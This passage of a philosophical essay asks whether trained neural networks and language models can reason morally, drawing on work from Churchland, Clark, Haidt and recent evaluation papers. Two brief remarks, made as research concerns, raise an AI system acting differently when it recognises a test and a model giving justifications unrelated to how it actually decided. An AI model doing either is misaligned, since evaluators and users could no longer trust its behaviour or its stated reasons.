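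Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, uses this result, known as the halting problem, against machines that learn their moral principles from data. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, in the time available.
2. The machine reaches a decision by running a program, which checks whether an act has some moral property and fits the machine's earlier commitments.
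3. Because of the halting problem, no separate checking machine could determine in advance, for every case, whether this program will finish.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the machine will always decide, and it is not a moral agent.

He imagines a military drone on its way to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. It has already judged the strike acceptable when a group of civilians gathers beside the target. The drone starts to reconsider, but its calculation never ends, so it carries out its last decision and bombs the base, killing the civilians without ever having decided to.

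Turing's theorem rules out a single method that can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, but we can still know that a particular program will. A program that counts to ten will finish, and so will a feedforward network, because activity passes through each layer once. The network described above stops after 3,100 multiplications. Similarly, no algorithm can determine, for every formula of standard first-order logic, whether it is valid, yet logicians routinely prove particular formulas valid.

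A recurrent network might calculate indefinitely, but an engineer can add a timer that calls off the strike if the drone has not decided within two seconds. Passamonti could fairly reply that running out of time is not a way of deciding. But the timer would have saved the civilians, and the fault in his example seems to lie mainly with whoever made bombing the default.

Passamonti concedes that the drone may well be able to compute many of its decisions, but he demands certainty, in advance, that it will compute all of them. He says that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", but he gives no argument for this, and it seems false. People freeze, and a frightened pilot may carry on towards the target only because she cannot think of anything else. If her brain is a kind of computer, Turing's theorem applies to it too. If it is not, someone would still have to show that it always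 reaches a decision.

Moral reasoning therefore doesn't require the ability to solve undecidable problems, since people manage without it. Passamonti is right to worry that nobody can read the principles a machine has learned and work out how it will behave in a new situation. That is a very good reason not to give the machine control of a bomb. But the worry concerns what we can know about the machine, which might still reason well even if we can't predict its behavior.

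### Who betrayed whom

Blame depends on who did what to whom. If Ann betrayed Ben, she owes him an apology, and if Ben betrayed Ann, he owes her one. Suppose that a feedforward network has one input unit for "Ann", one for "Ben" and one for "betrayed". It receives (1, 1, 1) in both cases. Training cannot make it blame a different person in each case, because the same input always produces the same output.

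A trainer could instead use separate units for Ann as betrayer, Ann as victim, Ben as betrayer and Ben as victim, so that the two cases give the network different inputs. But if Ann is the betrayer in every training case, the unit for Ben as betrayer is never active. The simple training rule changes weights only on active inputs, so the weight from that unit keeps its starting value. The network learns to blame Ann for betraying Ben but learns nothing about blaming Ben for betraying Ann.

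Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with the sentences "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Anyone who understands either sentence can understand the other. A classical system is systematic by default. It represents a betrayal as a relation with two places, betrayed(Ann, Ben), so it has everything it needs to represent betrayed(Ben, Ann). A rule such as "if x betrayed y, blame x" then covers both cases. A network might have the same ability, but being a network does not guarantee it.

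Goodale and Mascarenhas emphasise that Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for an explanation of systematicity. Speakers of a language with only four sentences could memorise all four as a list and behave perfectly systematically, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows exactly those four. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a classical system, but they denied that connectionism, as a theory of thought, explains why people are systematic.

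That is a serious objection to connectionism as a theory of the human mind, but it doesn't establish that a pattern detector cannot think structured thoughts. A network could have that ability for some further reason, such as its design or training. If Ben has betrayed Ann, she needs a judge who reliably blames Ben, whatever explains how the judge does it.

Connectionists have tried both design and training. Paul Smolensky accepted that systematicity needs explaining and proposed networks that bind each person to a role by multiplication. Let Ann's pattern be (1, 0) and Ben's (0, 1), and let the betrayer role be (1, 0) and the victim role (0, 1). To bind a person to a role, multiply each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's pattern. Ann as betrayer becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and Ben as victim becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), and adding them gives

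Ann betrayed Ben = (1, 0, 0, 1)

The same steps give

Ben betrayed Ann = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The first and third numbers now always give the betrayer's pattern, (1, 0) for Ann and (0, 1) for Ben. A network that reads those two positions will assign blame to the right person, even if that person was never the betrayer in its training examples. The drawback is that the designer supplied the roles. Goodale and Mascarenhas say that connectionist explanations of systematicity have so far always depended on strong constraints like this.

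Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to produce systematic behaviour in an ordinary network by training alone. They first tested 25 people on a made-up language in which nonsense words stand for rows of coloured circles. Some words name a colour, and others are instructions, such as to repeat the previous colour three times. After studying 14 examples, the participants had to work out the circles for 10 new strings, some of which combined the instructions with a colour word they had seen only on its own. The participants got 80.7 percent of the answers exactly right, and 72.5 percent where the answer was longer than any they had studied.

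The network was a transformer, so it was not recurrent. To train it to learn a new language from a few examples, Lake and Baroni used a long series of small languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. During the test, they kept its weights fixed and included the examples in its input. When they sampled from its possible answers, it was right 82.4 percent of the time, and 77.8 percent on longer answers. When it gave its top-rated answer every time, the best of their training runs scored 100 percent. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had mixed such mistakes into its training at about the human rate.

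They concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Later work has disputed this. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports a "severe lack of compositionality" in their approach, meaning that the network does not reliably build the meaning of a whole string from the meanings of its parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They generated 100 random strings in the original test language and tried each with every pairing of words and colours:

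| Result across all pairings | Strings |
|---|---|
| Always correct | 51 |
| Sometimes correct | 24 |
| Never correct | 25 |

The network's accuracy depended on which colour it had seen only on its own, although the colours should make no difference. On one string, with the examples in a fixed order, it was right 62 percent of the time when that colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow. A judge with the same fault might understand every betrayal except those committed by people with a particular name.

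The network also depended heavily on what it had practised. The rules in its training produced two to eight circles, and it could not learn a rule that repeated a colour nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably use such rules, although it had practised rules that produced fewer circles and rules that produced more.

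They did not test people on the new strings, but they strongly suspect that people would do better. An adult who can repeat a colour eight times could very likely repeat it nine times. But Lake and Baroni's participants got about a fifth of the original answers wrong, so people would probably make some mistakes on the new strings too.

Structured thought is a much better candidate for X than optimisation or undecidable problems. People need it to work out who owes whom an apology, and an ordinary network doesn't have it automatically. But Smolensky's design shows that a network can have some of it, and one small transformer's trouble with coloured circles does not show that training can never produce the rest.

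### What recurrence adds

Moral reasoning also involves past events. Whether Ann has wronged Ben today may depend on a promise she made on Monday, and a network that responds only to the present input cannot take that promise into account. A single recurrent unit can keep track of whether the promise is in force. It can do this with a weight of +2 on "promise made", −2 on "Ben releases her", +1 on its own previous state, and a bias of −0.5, if it is on whenever the total is above zero.

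| Day | Event | Own previous state | Total | Promise in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ann promises | 0 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | Yes |
| Tuesday | Nothing | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Wednesday | Ben releases her | 1 | −2 + 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | No |
| Thursday | Nothing | 0 | −0.5 | No |

On Tuesday and Thursday the unit receives the same input from outside, but it responds differently because of what happened earlier.

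A recurrent network can also repeat a step as often as a problem requires, using the same weights each time. Suppose Ben's secret has passed from Ann to Cara, from Cara to Dan, and so on. To find out who first broke his confidence, someone has to work back along the chain, asking each person who told them. A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't trace a long enough chain.

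Mathematicians have proved that recurrent networks with suitable weights can compute anything that a digital computer can. If moral reasoning is a kind of computation, some recurrent network could do it. This refutes the claim that no network could carry out the necessary steps, but it provides little evidence that a trained network will reason.

The proofs start from weights that a mathematician has chosen, much as someone had to choose the four numbers in the promise unit. Training has to find the weights from examples, and the result about threshold units shows that the best weights may exist even though nobody has a tractable way of finding them. The standard proofs also let the network run for as long as it needs and let a unit's activity have unlimited decimal places, which no brain or chip can do. "Anything computable" also includes immoral reasoning, such as a swindler's. It includes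 running a symbolic program too, and a network that reasons only by running one does not support the connectionists' case.

### Acting for reasons

Even a network that kept track of promises and betrayals might only be reproducing regularities in its training. Groff and Symons make this objection in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* by distinguishing two levels of virtue in Aristotle. A nice teenager has good habits and wants to do the right thing. A wise adult also has *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to tell what a particular situation requires and when to make an exception to a rule. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a trained machine could be as good as the teenager, but they deny that it could have the adult's practical wisdom.

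In one of Groff and Symons's examples, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is away. She then gets a chance to hear a band she has always wanted to see, but the concert is too far away for her to get back the same day. A teenager insists that a promise is a promise, while a wise adult may think that breaking this one would be forgivable. Groff and Symons think that a machine could only rank the concert against the promise arbitrarily. If its trainers had used some examples of respect for persons and others of fairness, it would need a way to choose between those principles when they conflicted. A third set of examples might provide one, but the machine might then need a way to rank that training against the rest.

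This regress would stop the wise adult too, because if every ranking needs a further ranking behind it, she can never begin. Groff and Symons say that she has the power of practical wisdom, which does not work by rules or generalisations. A connectionist can reply that a network does not need a master principle either. Its weights can let it respond to the promise, the geraniums and the concert together, just as the small network in the earlier example responded to pleasure and cruelty together. It might rank them badly, but we would have to test it to find out, and Groff and Symons mostly say that it is difficult to imagine how training could produce the ability.

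Critics also argue that practical circumstances keep changing, so no fixed set of training cases can cover them. But new cases usually resemble old ones in some respects, and people also judge worst when they have no relevant experience, as in the case of an overcrowded lifeboat.

Groff and Symons's argument relies heavily on their definition of practical wisdom. If practical wisdom is, by definition, something that no regularity can describe, then a machine that operates by regularities cannot have it. But we would then need evidence that human beings have it. Groff and Symons acknowledge that anyone who believes in practical wisdom has to give up the common view that causation consists of regular sequences of events, and that little of their argument would persuade a Kantian or a utilitarian. Most people who want a wise judge would be satisfied with one who reliably judges well in difficult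 and unfamiliar cases, and the definition doesn't rule out a network that does this.

Even if each part of a device only multiplies and adds, it does not follow that the device cannot be wise. Stenseke's reply to the claim that rule-following machines cannot be virtuous applies here too, because a whole need not share the limits of its parts. A neuron either fires fully or not at all, yet a brain with about 86 billion of them can think about courage. This reply does not show that a network can be wise, because some limits of the parts do carry over. If every unit in a network passes on its weighted sum unchanged, adding hidden layers achieves nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. With a threshold in each hidden unit, the network can make pleasure count for one act and against another.

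Another version of the objection concerns what the numbers in a network mean. The boxing unit multiplies its "harm" input by −2. If the trainer relabelled that input "rain", the unit would work exactly as before, so only the trainer knows that the case is about someone getting hurt. Ferreira (2020), in *Virtue and Artificial Moral Intelligence*, argues that a judge of virtue has to interpret the numbers as tangible situations, and has to understand how an act reflects a disposition and how that disposition matters in the agent's life as a whole. To call a man generous, for example, the judge must know what a gift is and whether he gives when nobody is watching.

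Ferreira is right that a judge needs such an understanding, but he treats it as a matter of degree and proposes a scale of how suitable AI systems are for these judgments. The boxing unit would be at the bottom. A robot that can see a child fall, predict that she will cry, and fetch her mother would be somewhat higher, because its internal patterns are connected to events in the world. The objection is therefore strong against networks that receive ready-made labels, but weaker against those with richer connections to what they judge.

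Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, discuss the difference between acting for reasons and merely conforming to them. They begin with John Rawls's idea that citizens need a sense of justice, which includes the capacity to act from principles of justice "and not merely in accordance with" them. Someone who keeps to fair terms only while they suit her will abandon them when she becomes powerful enough. On their reading, she lacks a commitment that would survive a change in circumstances, and such a commitment does not require any particular feeling. They see no conceptual reason why a non-sentient AI system could not have one.

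They suggest running a system through simulated votes that place it sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, to see whether it supports fair terms in both positions. Nobody can run such an experiment on a citizen's whole life. But they acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

They do not think any current system has the full capacity, and they doubt that a transformer alone ever will. They expect that designers would have to build the capacity in deliberately.

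Robustness also seems too weak a standard by itself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would allow the commitment to come partly from a separate monitor that blocks unjust actions before the system carries them out. A man whose bodyguard grabs his wrist whenever he reaches for someone's wallet will never steal, whatever the circumstances, but he is not honest.

They also mention that it could help to tell the difference if researchers altered a pattern of activity inside a language model, as they sometimes can, and observed how its reasoning changed. Suppose that a system changes the subject at a dinner after a cruel joke. If it stops doing so when researchers suppress its pattern for humiliation, but not when they suppress its pattern for boredom, they have some reason to think that it changed the subject because the joke was humiliating, and not out of boredom as the lout did.

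## Giving, weighing and revising moral reasons

The morning after the dinner, the man who made the joke phones the guest to complain that she cut him off. She asks whether he noticed the other man's face, and says the smile never moved. He had thought he was teasing a friend, but when he remembers the smile, he sees that he humiliated the other man.

Churchland thinks that in most moral arguments, two people have matched the same situation to different prototypes, and each draws attention to features that make it look more like their own prototype. In the invented space used earlier, the centre for humiliation was (0.9, 0.3) and the centre for teasing was (0.2, 0.8). Suppose the joker's memory of the evening first produces (0.4, 0.6), which is about 0.28 from teasing and 0.58 from humiliation. Once he thinks about the smile, it produces (0.65, 0.45), which is about 0.57 from teasing and 0.29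 from humiliation. The memory is now closer to humiliation, so he has changed his mind without deducing anything from a principle.

In *Moral conflict and moral reasoning*, Churchland applies this view to abortion. One side cites the right of any innocent human person to go on living, and the other cites a woman's right to control her own reproduction. He thinks quoting these rules rarely settles anything, because the two sides disagree about whether the early fetus is a person. Defenders of choice say it has no brain, consciousness or character, and is no more a person than a newly planted acorn is an oak. Their opponents say that God gives the egg a soul at fertilisation, and that acorns don't have souls. The defenders reply that nobody has verified that the egg receives a soul. Their opponents then ask when the fetus begins to acquire rights, and why one may not kill a newborn baby if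 one may end the life of a fetus.

Churchland is right that neither rule yields a verdict until people agree on who counts as a person, but that agreement settles less than he suggests. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson granted, for the sake of argument, that the fetus is a person. She compared an unwanted pregnancy to waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. The violinist is a person, yet many people think you may disconnect him. Churchland could accept this as one more comparison with a familiar kind of case. The question about newborns is harder for him to accommodate, because people who ask it want to show that the other side's position has a consequence its defenders cannot accept, not to persuade them to see a newborn as a clutch of cells.

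### Inconsistency, inference and manipulation

A father lets his sixteen-year-old son stay out until midnight but tells the boy's twin sister to be home by ten. Each decision fits a prototype, because he sees a boy having fun and a girl in danger. His daughter points out that they are the same age and walk home along the same road.

On Churchland's account, the daughter is drawing attention to the similarities so that her father will see her evening as he sees her brother's. He might, but he might instead make her brother come home at ten too, or find a relevant difference, such as a man who has been following girls along that road. Her complaint gives him a reason to change something but doesn't specify what. To respond to it, he has to compare two of his own decisions. A network that classifies one evening at a time never makes this comparison. A recurrent network could keep the first decision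 active while it processes the second, but it would also have to treat the mismatch as a fault.

People can also argue from a principle to a conclusion that nobody wanted. Suppose a town councillor has said that anyone who cheats on expenses should resign. An auditor then finds that he claimed taxi fares for evenings when he walked. To him this doesn't look like cheating, which he associates with holidays and second homes. The conclusion follows all the same:

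1. Any councillor who knowingly makes a false claim should resign.
2. I knowingly made a false claim.
3. So I should resign.

The conclusion follows fully from the premises even if his case only slightly resembles typical cheating. If both premises are true, he should resign. He may accept this and still see himself as a decent man who was careless about taxis. The argument would then have changed what he thinks he should do without moving his case to a different prototype.

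He could also revise the principle to allow false claims under £50. But then he would owe an apology to a colleague whom he forced out over £30 of stamps. He has to decide whether he is more confident of the principle or of his judgment about the taxis, and the colleague's case is relevant to both.

Trained recognition partly explains how people give, weigh and revise moral reasons. Campbell and Hunter (2000), in *Moral Epistemology Naturalized*, describe a puzzle about how anyone could establish a moral principle. Only examples seem able to support one, but Kant argued that people need a principle to tell that an example is morally relevant. Churchland's account offers a solution, because a person can recognise that £30 worth of stamps is a small matter before she has any principle about expenses. She can then use that judgment to test a principle, and use the principle to test her other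 judgments. Churchland could add that students learn to recognise valid inferences by practice, as they learn to recognise anything else. That seems true, but in this case they learn to recognise a pattern in sentences.

A different problem is that if arguing well were just a matter of moving a listener's activation to a different prototype, successful manipulation would be good argument. A campaigner against abortion might move people this way by showing them a photograph of a smiling baby, and a campaigner for choice might do it by repeating "clutch of cells" until the phrase sticks. Flattery or a sad tune might also work.

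Churchland thinks some ways of categorising the fetus are better than others, since he says that people should do it "rationally and accurately". Sometimes later events show who was accurate. For example, a child who wrongly sees Johnny as a thief expects Michael to protest about his banana, but Michael doesn't. The two sides in the abortion debate, however, may expect the same heartbeat in the same week, so later observations need not prove either side wrong. Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to connectionism, complains that Churchland says little about how such debates end. Clark presumes that the answer must depend on how useful each prototype is for getting along in society, but usefulness can't be enough, because slave owners also found their prototypes useful.

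A better test is whether the persuasion would still work if the speaker honestly explained it. The guest can tell the joker, "I mentioned the smile because it shows that he was hurt", and the joker will be at least as convinced as before. A salesman who said, "I mentioned your late mother because you spend more when you're upset", would probably weaken his pitch. The test isn't perfect, since some customers would buy anyway. But it requires the listener to ask whether what changed his mind was a good reason for changing it, and Churchland's description leaves this out. The father and the councillor also had to examine their own judgments, and Clark thinks that people do this largely with the help of words.

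### Clark on what words add

Clark accepts the connectionist account of basic skill, but in *Word and Action* (2000) he objects that its defenders give language too small a role. Churchland had called stateable rules a "pale and partial reflection" of a person's moral character. Clark replies that this is like calling the rake and the plough pale reflections of a farmer's ability to farm. A plough lets the farmer use her skill on ground she could not otherwise cultivate.

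Clark had argued in 1996 that several people often have to solve a moral problem together. The woman who is thinking of moving her father into a care home has a brother, who refuses to have him moved. Their father wants to stay near his garden, and she can't leave work at three every day. Each of them can state their position in a sentence, which leaves out nearly everything they know and feel but gives the others something to answer. After a few rounds, the family may agree to try a paid carer for a month. The Dreyfuses thought that maxims were mainly for beginners, and their model of an expert was a chess player. Moral experts, unlike chess players, often have to reach agreement with the people their decisions affect, so Clark considers these short statements as necessary for them as for novices.

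By 2000, Clark was also claiming that words help individuals to notice moral patterns in the first place. Learning methods that start without special knowledge of a subject tend to find surface regularities in the data and miss those that depend on relations. One remedy is to recode the data. The poker hands 9-10-J-Q-K and 10-J-Q-K-A are both sequences, but a learner might not notice what they have in common. If someone has labelled both hands "straight", the learner only needs to notice that they share a label.

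Clark supports this with an experiment on chimpanzees by Thompson and colleagues. They trained the animals to associate one plastic token with pairs of matching objects and another with pairs that did not match. The chimpanzees could then judge whether two pairs showed the same relation:

| First pair | Second pair | Tokens | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cups | Two shoes | Match, match | Yes |
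| Cup and shoe | Ball and banana | No match, no match | Yes |
| Two cups | Cup and shoe | Match, no match | No |

Chimpanzees without the token training could not learn to do this. Clark conjectures that each pair reminded the trained animals of its token, so they only had to judge whether two remembered tokens were alike, rather than compare the relations themselves.

The father with the twins could get similar help from words. His son's evening and his daughter's may feel quite different to him. But if he labels the circumstances "same" and his decisions "allowed" and "forbidden", the labels conflict, and a pattern detector can learn to notice that. This gives connectionists a good reply to the objection about inconsistency. The evidence for it is still thin, because the chimpanzees were comparing cups and shoes, which are very different from the promises, duties and rights that Clark thinks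 people learn to see with the help of labels.

Putting a thought into words also keeps it stable while someone examines it. Clark adopts the linguist Ray Jackendoff's suggestion that language lets people attend to abstract parts of their thinking, such as reasons and hypothetical situations. The councillor can write down his principle and reread it the next day in the same words, even if a different principle would now suit him better. Clark calls maxims anchor points because they help people remember what they have agreed while they approach a problem from several directions.

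Bruce Hunter, one of the editors of the volume in which Clark's paper appeared, objected that words might help people learn about morality and judge one another without any rule guiding what an individual does. Clark answers that people also judge themselves. A woman about to cancel a visit to her aunt may ask herself how she would feel if someone did that to her, or whether she is being a coward. She has learned these questions from other people's criticisms, and her answer may change what she does. Wheeler (2004) sees much to recommend in Clark's treatment of this kind of silent rehearsal but thinks it still faces significant difficulties.

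Clark recognizes that a new word doesn't always improve people's thinking, because every moral vocabulary makes some patterns easier to see and hides others. One of his examples is the right to refuse medical treatment even when refusal means death. If people start calling this the "right to die", they may find it natural to argue that a patient also has a right to a doctor's help in dying. Whether or not the argument is good, the label makes it attractive before anyone has defended it. Language can therefore manipulate people as well as help them reason, but critics can quote a phrase and object to it, which they can't do with a sad tune.

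### What Churchland conceded

Churchland welcomed much of this. In *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), he called Clark's essay "a step forward from which there should be no retreat" and agreed that an account of moral thinking that considers only the brain misses something vital. He compared public language to pencil and paper, which make adding large numbers easier and more reliable than doing the whole sum in one's head. People can similarly move part of their moral thinking into conversations, laws and court procedures.

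In the reprint of this reply in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland lists three benefits of stated rules. A society can accumulate useful advice for much longer than a lifetime, its members can discuss how to apply that advice, and they can identify and punish violations consistently. He thinks these practices could improve human life even more than Clark suggests, and that most moral progress is still to come.

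Churchland still holds that the basic form of moral thinking does not use language. He writes that rules "do not bring moral reasoning into existence for the first time". He thinks people manage most of their social lives without stating rules, and bring them in when something has gone wrong. Even then, a rule is useless to someone who can't recognise the things it mentions. "Do not humiliate your guests" would not have helped the joker, who didn't see that he was humiliating anyone.

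Churchland's account of reasoning without language begins with prediction. An animal that catches a mouse has to anticipate where the mouse will be a moment later. He then supposes that many animals can replay such sequences without acting on them, as people do when they daydream. A woman wondering whether to tell her brother about a debt might imagine the argument that would follow, then their mother walking in on it, and decide to wait. She could reach that decision without putting any of it into words.

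This is a convincing example of reasoning about consequences. It is less clear how imagining a series of scenes could show the father that his two decisions conflict, because each scene might seem fine to him. Clark can accept that rules depend on perception, but he adds that some perception depends on words. The two claims are compatible if a child first learns to recognise simple things like crying, then learns words for them, and uses those words to recognise less obvious things like double standards.

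In a rejoinder, *Making Moral Space*, Clark says that he and Churchland share a connectionist picture of the brain and that it is hard to say exactly what divides them. He thinks they disagree about the role of moral talk and about what morality and moral progress are. Aunt Betty's case suggests an experiment on the role of moral talk. She shared out pastries fairly after she lost her language, but nobody reports checking whether she could tell that a parent was applying different standards to two children. If people with global aphasia can tell this as well as anyone else, adults don't need words to detect inconsistency, although they might have needed them to learn how.

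In the note mentioned earlier, DeMoss reports a similar dispute between Dennett and Churchland about thinking in general. Dennett compares the conscious human mind to a virtual machine, a program that makes one kind of computer behave like another. The brain's networks do many things at once, but when people learn a language, they acquire habits that make the brain work more like a machine that takes one step at a time. These habits let them review and rehearse thoughts that would otherwise vanish before they could think about them. Churchland thinks recurrence makes this extra machine unnecessary.

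Recurrence explains how one thought can follow another, and the promise unit described earlier shows that a network can retain information without words. A daydream is also a sequence of thoughts, but in an argument people can go back to an earlier step, decide that it was wrong, and withdraw whatever depended on it. Churchland may be right that a recurrent network could learn to do this without language, and Dennett may still be right that human beings learn to do it through language.

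### Is giving reasons part of the skill?

Clark treats words as tools that extend a skill. Julia Annas, a philosopher who works on ancient ethics, makes a stronger claim in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). She argues that virtue is like a practical skill, and that someone who can't explain what they are doing has only a knack, not a skill. She takes the distinction from Plato, whose Socrates says cookery is only a knack, because cooks aim to please people but can't explain what they do.

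Annas's argument depends on how people learn. An apprentice electrician who merely copies her teacher will try to wire the next house like the last one. To wire a different house well, she has to know why he ran the cable where he did, and he has to be able to tell her. She may later work quickly without thinking about the reasons, but Annas expects her to be able to give them when her own apprentice asks.

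This need not conflict with Ryle's example of the wit who can't give a recipe for jokes, or with the dinner guest, who might say only that "it was getting awkward", because giving a reason is easier than stating a rule. The guest can say "he was hurt" without being able to say when to interrupt a joke. If she couldn't say even that, and didn't agree when someone else suggested it, we might wonder whether she had interrupted out of boredom.

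After her stroke, Aunt Betty could not give a reason in words, but it would be odd to conclude that her kindness had gone from a skill to a mere knack. Perhaps she could still have pointed to the crying child. So the ability to explain oneself is better seen as evidence of a skill, and a way to improve it and teach it, than as an essential part of it.

Alison Hills gives a more detailed account of what a person can do if she understands why something is right or wrong. *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) discusses someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trustworthy friend told her so. On Hills's view, this person may know that it is wrong without understanding why. If she understood, she could follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She could also draw the conclusion from the reasons for it, and do the same in a similar case where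 the reasons were slightly different.

Some of these abilities require language and others may not. A network that classifies cases well enough might draw the right conclusion from the relevant features, and change it when the features change, without explaining itself. It would have part of what Hills calls moral understanding, but it would lack the ability to give reasons, which matters to anyone its decisions affect. For example, a man who is refused a place in a hostel can't challenge the network's reasons if it gives him only a score.

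Annas and Hills both assume that the reasons people give have something to do with their judgments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks they often don't. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argues that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support them, as a lawyer does for a client. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. Many mention the danger of inbreeding until someone reminds them of the contraception. When they run out of reasons, some say they can't explain why but just know it is wrong.

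Haidt's theory fits Churchland's claim that moral judgment is mostly fast recognition. It also resembles Churchland's account of argument, because Haidt thinks that when one person's reasons persuade another, they usually do so by triggering a new intuition. But it makes the problem of manipulation worse, because if people mostly invent their reasons after they judge, a fluent explanation may show only that the speaker is good at explaining.

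One reply is that the people in Haidt's example had better reasons than he thought. Royzman, Kim and Leeman repeated the study in 2015 and found that many participants doubted that the brother and sister would come to no harm. Someone with this doubt has a reason for her verdict, even if the story is written to exclude it. But agreeing with a reason when a researcher suggests it does not show that she had it in mind from the start.

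David Pizarro and Paul Bloom make a more general reply in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003). They accept that many moral judgments are fast and automatic but argue that earlier reasoning can shape them. DeMoss's undergraduate instantly hesitates over the ham sandwich, but only because she has been reading about animal rights. If she later gives a reason for not taking it, that reason may still be the true one. Haidt's evidence shows that people's stated reasons are unreliable reports of what moved them on a particular occasion, but reasons may still sometimes move them.

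### Networks that reason in words

Churchland and Clark were writing about brains. Unlike the artificial networks they knew, large language models hold conversations, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The models can build on this text as they go, so it could help them in some of the ways Clark says language helps people.

Written reasoning can serve as a model's memory. A model tracing how Ben's secret reached Dan can write "Dan heard it from Cara", use that sentence to look for the person who told Cara, and continue for as many steps as it has room to write, even though its number of layers is fixed. It can also write down that a father allowed one twin what he forbade the other in the same circumstances, which puts the conflict in the text where the model can detect it. And because the reasoning is in ordinary language, someone who disagrees with a step can say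 so, and the model can try again.

A language model gets from one sentence to the next by using its trained weights, whereas a classical program applies explicit rules. This is a reply to the objection that a network that works with sentences, as a classical program does, is no longer a mere pattern detector. Similarly, a person who works out a problem on paper does not become a digital computer. If Clark is right, people rarely rely on pattern detection alone, so critics who say that it cannot produce moral reasoning by itself may be right about people too. But that would not show that a pattern detector that can use language is unable to reason.

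A stronger reason for caution is that a model trained only on text has learned the word "hurt" from its connections with other words. A child has seen people cry before she learns the word, so she can connect it with what she saw. If Churchland is right that rules are useless to anyone who can't recognise what they mention, the model might be unable to use the moral rules it states. Still, text contains a great deal of information about what hurts people and what they do about it, and some models also learn from pictures and sound. Researchers can test how well such a model recognises hurt in unfamiliar cases.

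Haidt's worry about people also applies to models. A model might reach a verdict in one way and write an unrelated justification for it, particularly if its trainers rewarded explanations that sounded good. Researchers have begun to test for this by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If a model writes that Cara heard the secret from Ann, and it still blames Ann after researchers change "Ann" to "Eve", its verdict did not depend on that sentence.

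Even a model that passes this test may not revise its views as a person does. After the phone call, the joker may notice the next fixed smile for himself, because the conversation has changed how he sees such evenings. A language model can use a correction as long as it remains in the model's input. The model's weights normally stay the same, so the correction won't affect a new conversation unless some record of it is included there.

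## What trained networks do with moral cases

A researcher could describe the dinner to a language model and ask whether the joke was acceptable. If the model said no, as most people would, it might only be repeating a verdict attached to a similar story in its training data. The researcher could then reword the story, or add that it was raining outside. If the verdict changed, the model must have responded to something irrelevant. An unchanged verdict would be less conclusive, because a model that condemned every joke would also give the same answer each time.

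In a harder test, the story leaves out the word "humiliated" and mentions the man's smile along with the soup, the candles and an argument about parking. The researcher then asks what matters morally. A model that picks out the smile has shown part of moral know-how, but not the ability to act well. The researcher could also ask the model for reasons and check whether its verdict depends on them. This test bears most directly on the claim that networks cannot reason morally.

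Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*. They call the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs "moral performance", and reserve "moral competence" for producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Their main worry is what they call the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises as the possibility that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments.

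### Early experiments

In the 2000s, Guarini trained small networks on cases of killing and letting die, and they learned to classify cases as permissible or impermissible. He concluded in 2006 that a network can do some of this classifying without explicitly using principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify a case.

An example shows why reclassifying is harder. Suppose a woman thinks a doctor may let a suffering patient die but may not give him a fatal injection. When a friend asks what the difference is, she can't find one that satisfies her, so she changes her mind about the injection. She has compared two of her own verdicts, as the father of the twins had to. A trainer can make a network change its verdict by supplying a new label, but then the trainer has done the reconsidering. Guarini's result therefore supports the objection about reasoning more than the objection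 about complexity. The result applies less clearly to language models, which can take in both cases and the friend's question at once.

Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, studied conduct instead of classification. His simulated world has a home island and four outer islands, only one of which has food at any time. Each day, 100 agents cross bridges to look for food, and each has a 10 percent chance of falling into the water. When one agent asks another where the food is, the other can tell the truth or lie. When an agent calls for help from the water, the other can attempt a rescue or ignore the call, and when an agent begs for a meal, the other can share its food or refuse.

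These responses depend on three numbers between −1 and +1, one each for honesty, courage and generosity. Courage, for example, runs from cowardice at −1 to recklessness at +1, following Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes. When an agent falls into the stream, the simulation picks a stream level between −1 and +1, and a passing agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than that level. The simulation then draws another number from the same range, and both agents survive if it is above the stream level and drown if it is below.

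Suppose that every number in the range is equally likely. At a stream level of −0.5, a rescue succeeds 75 percent of the time, so an attempt leaves on average

2 × 0.75 = 1.5

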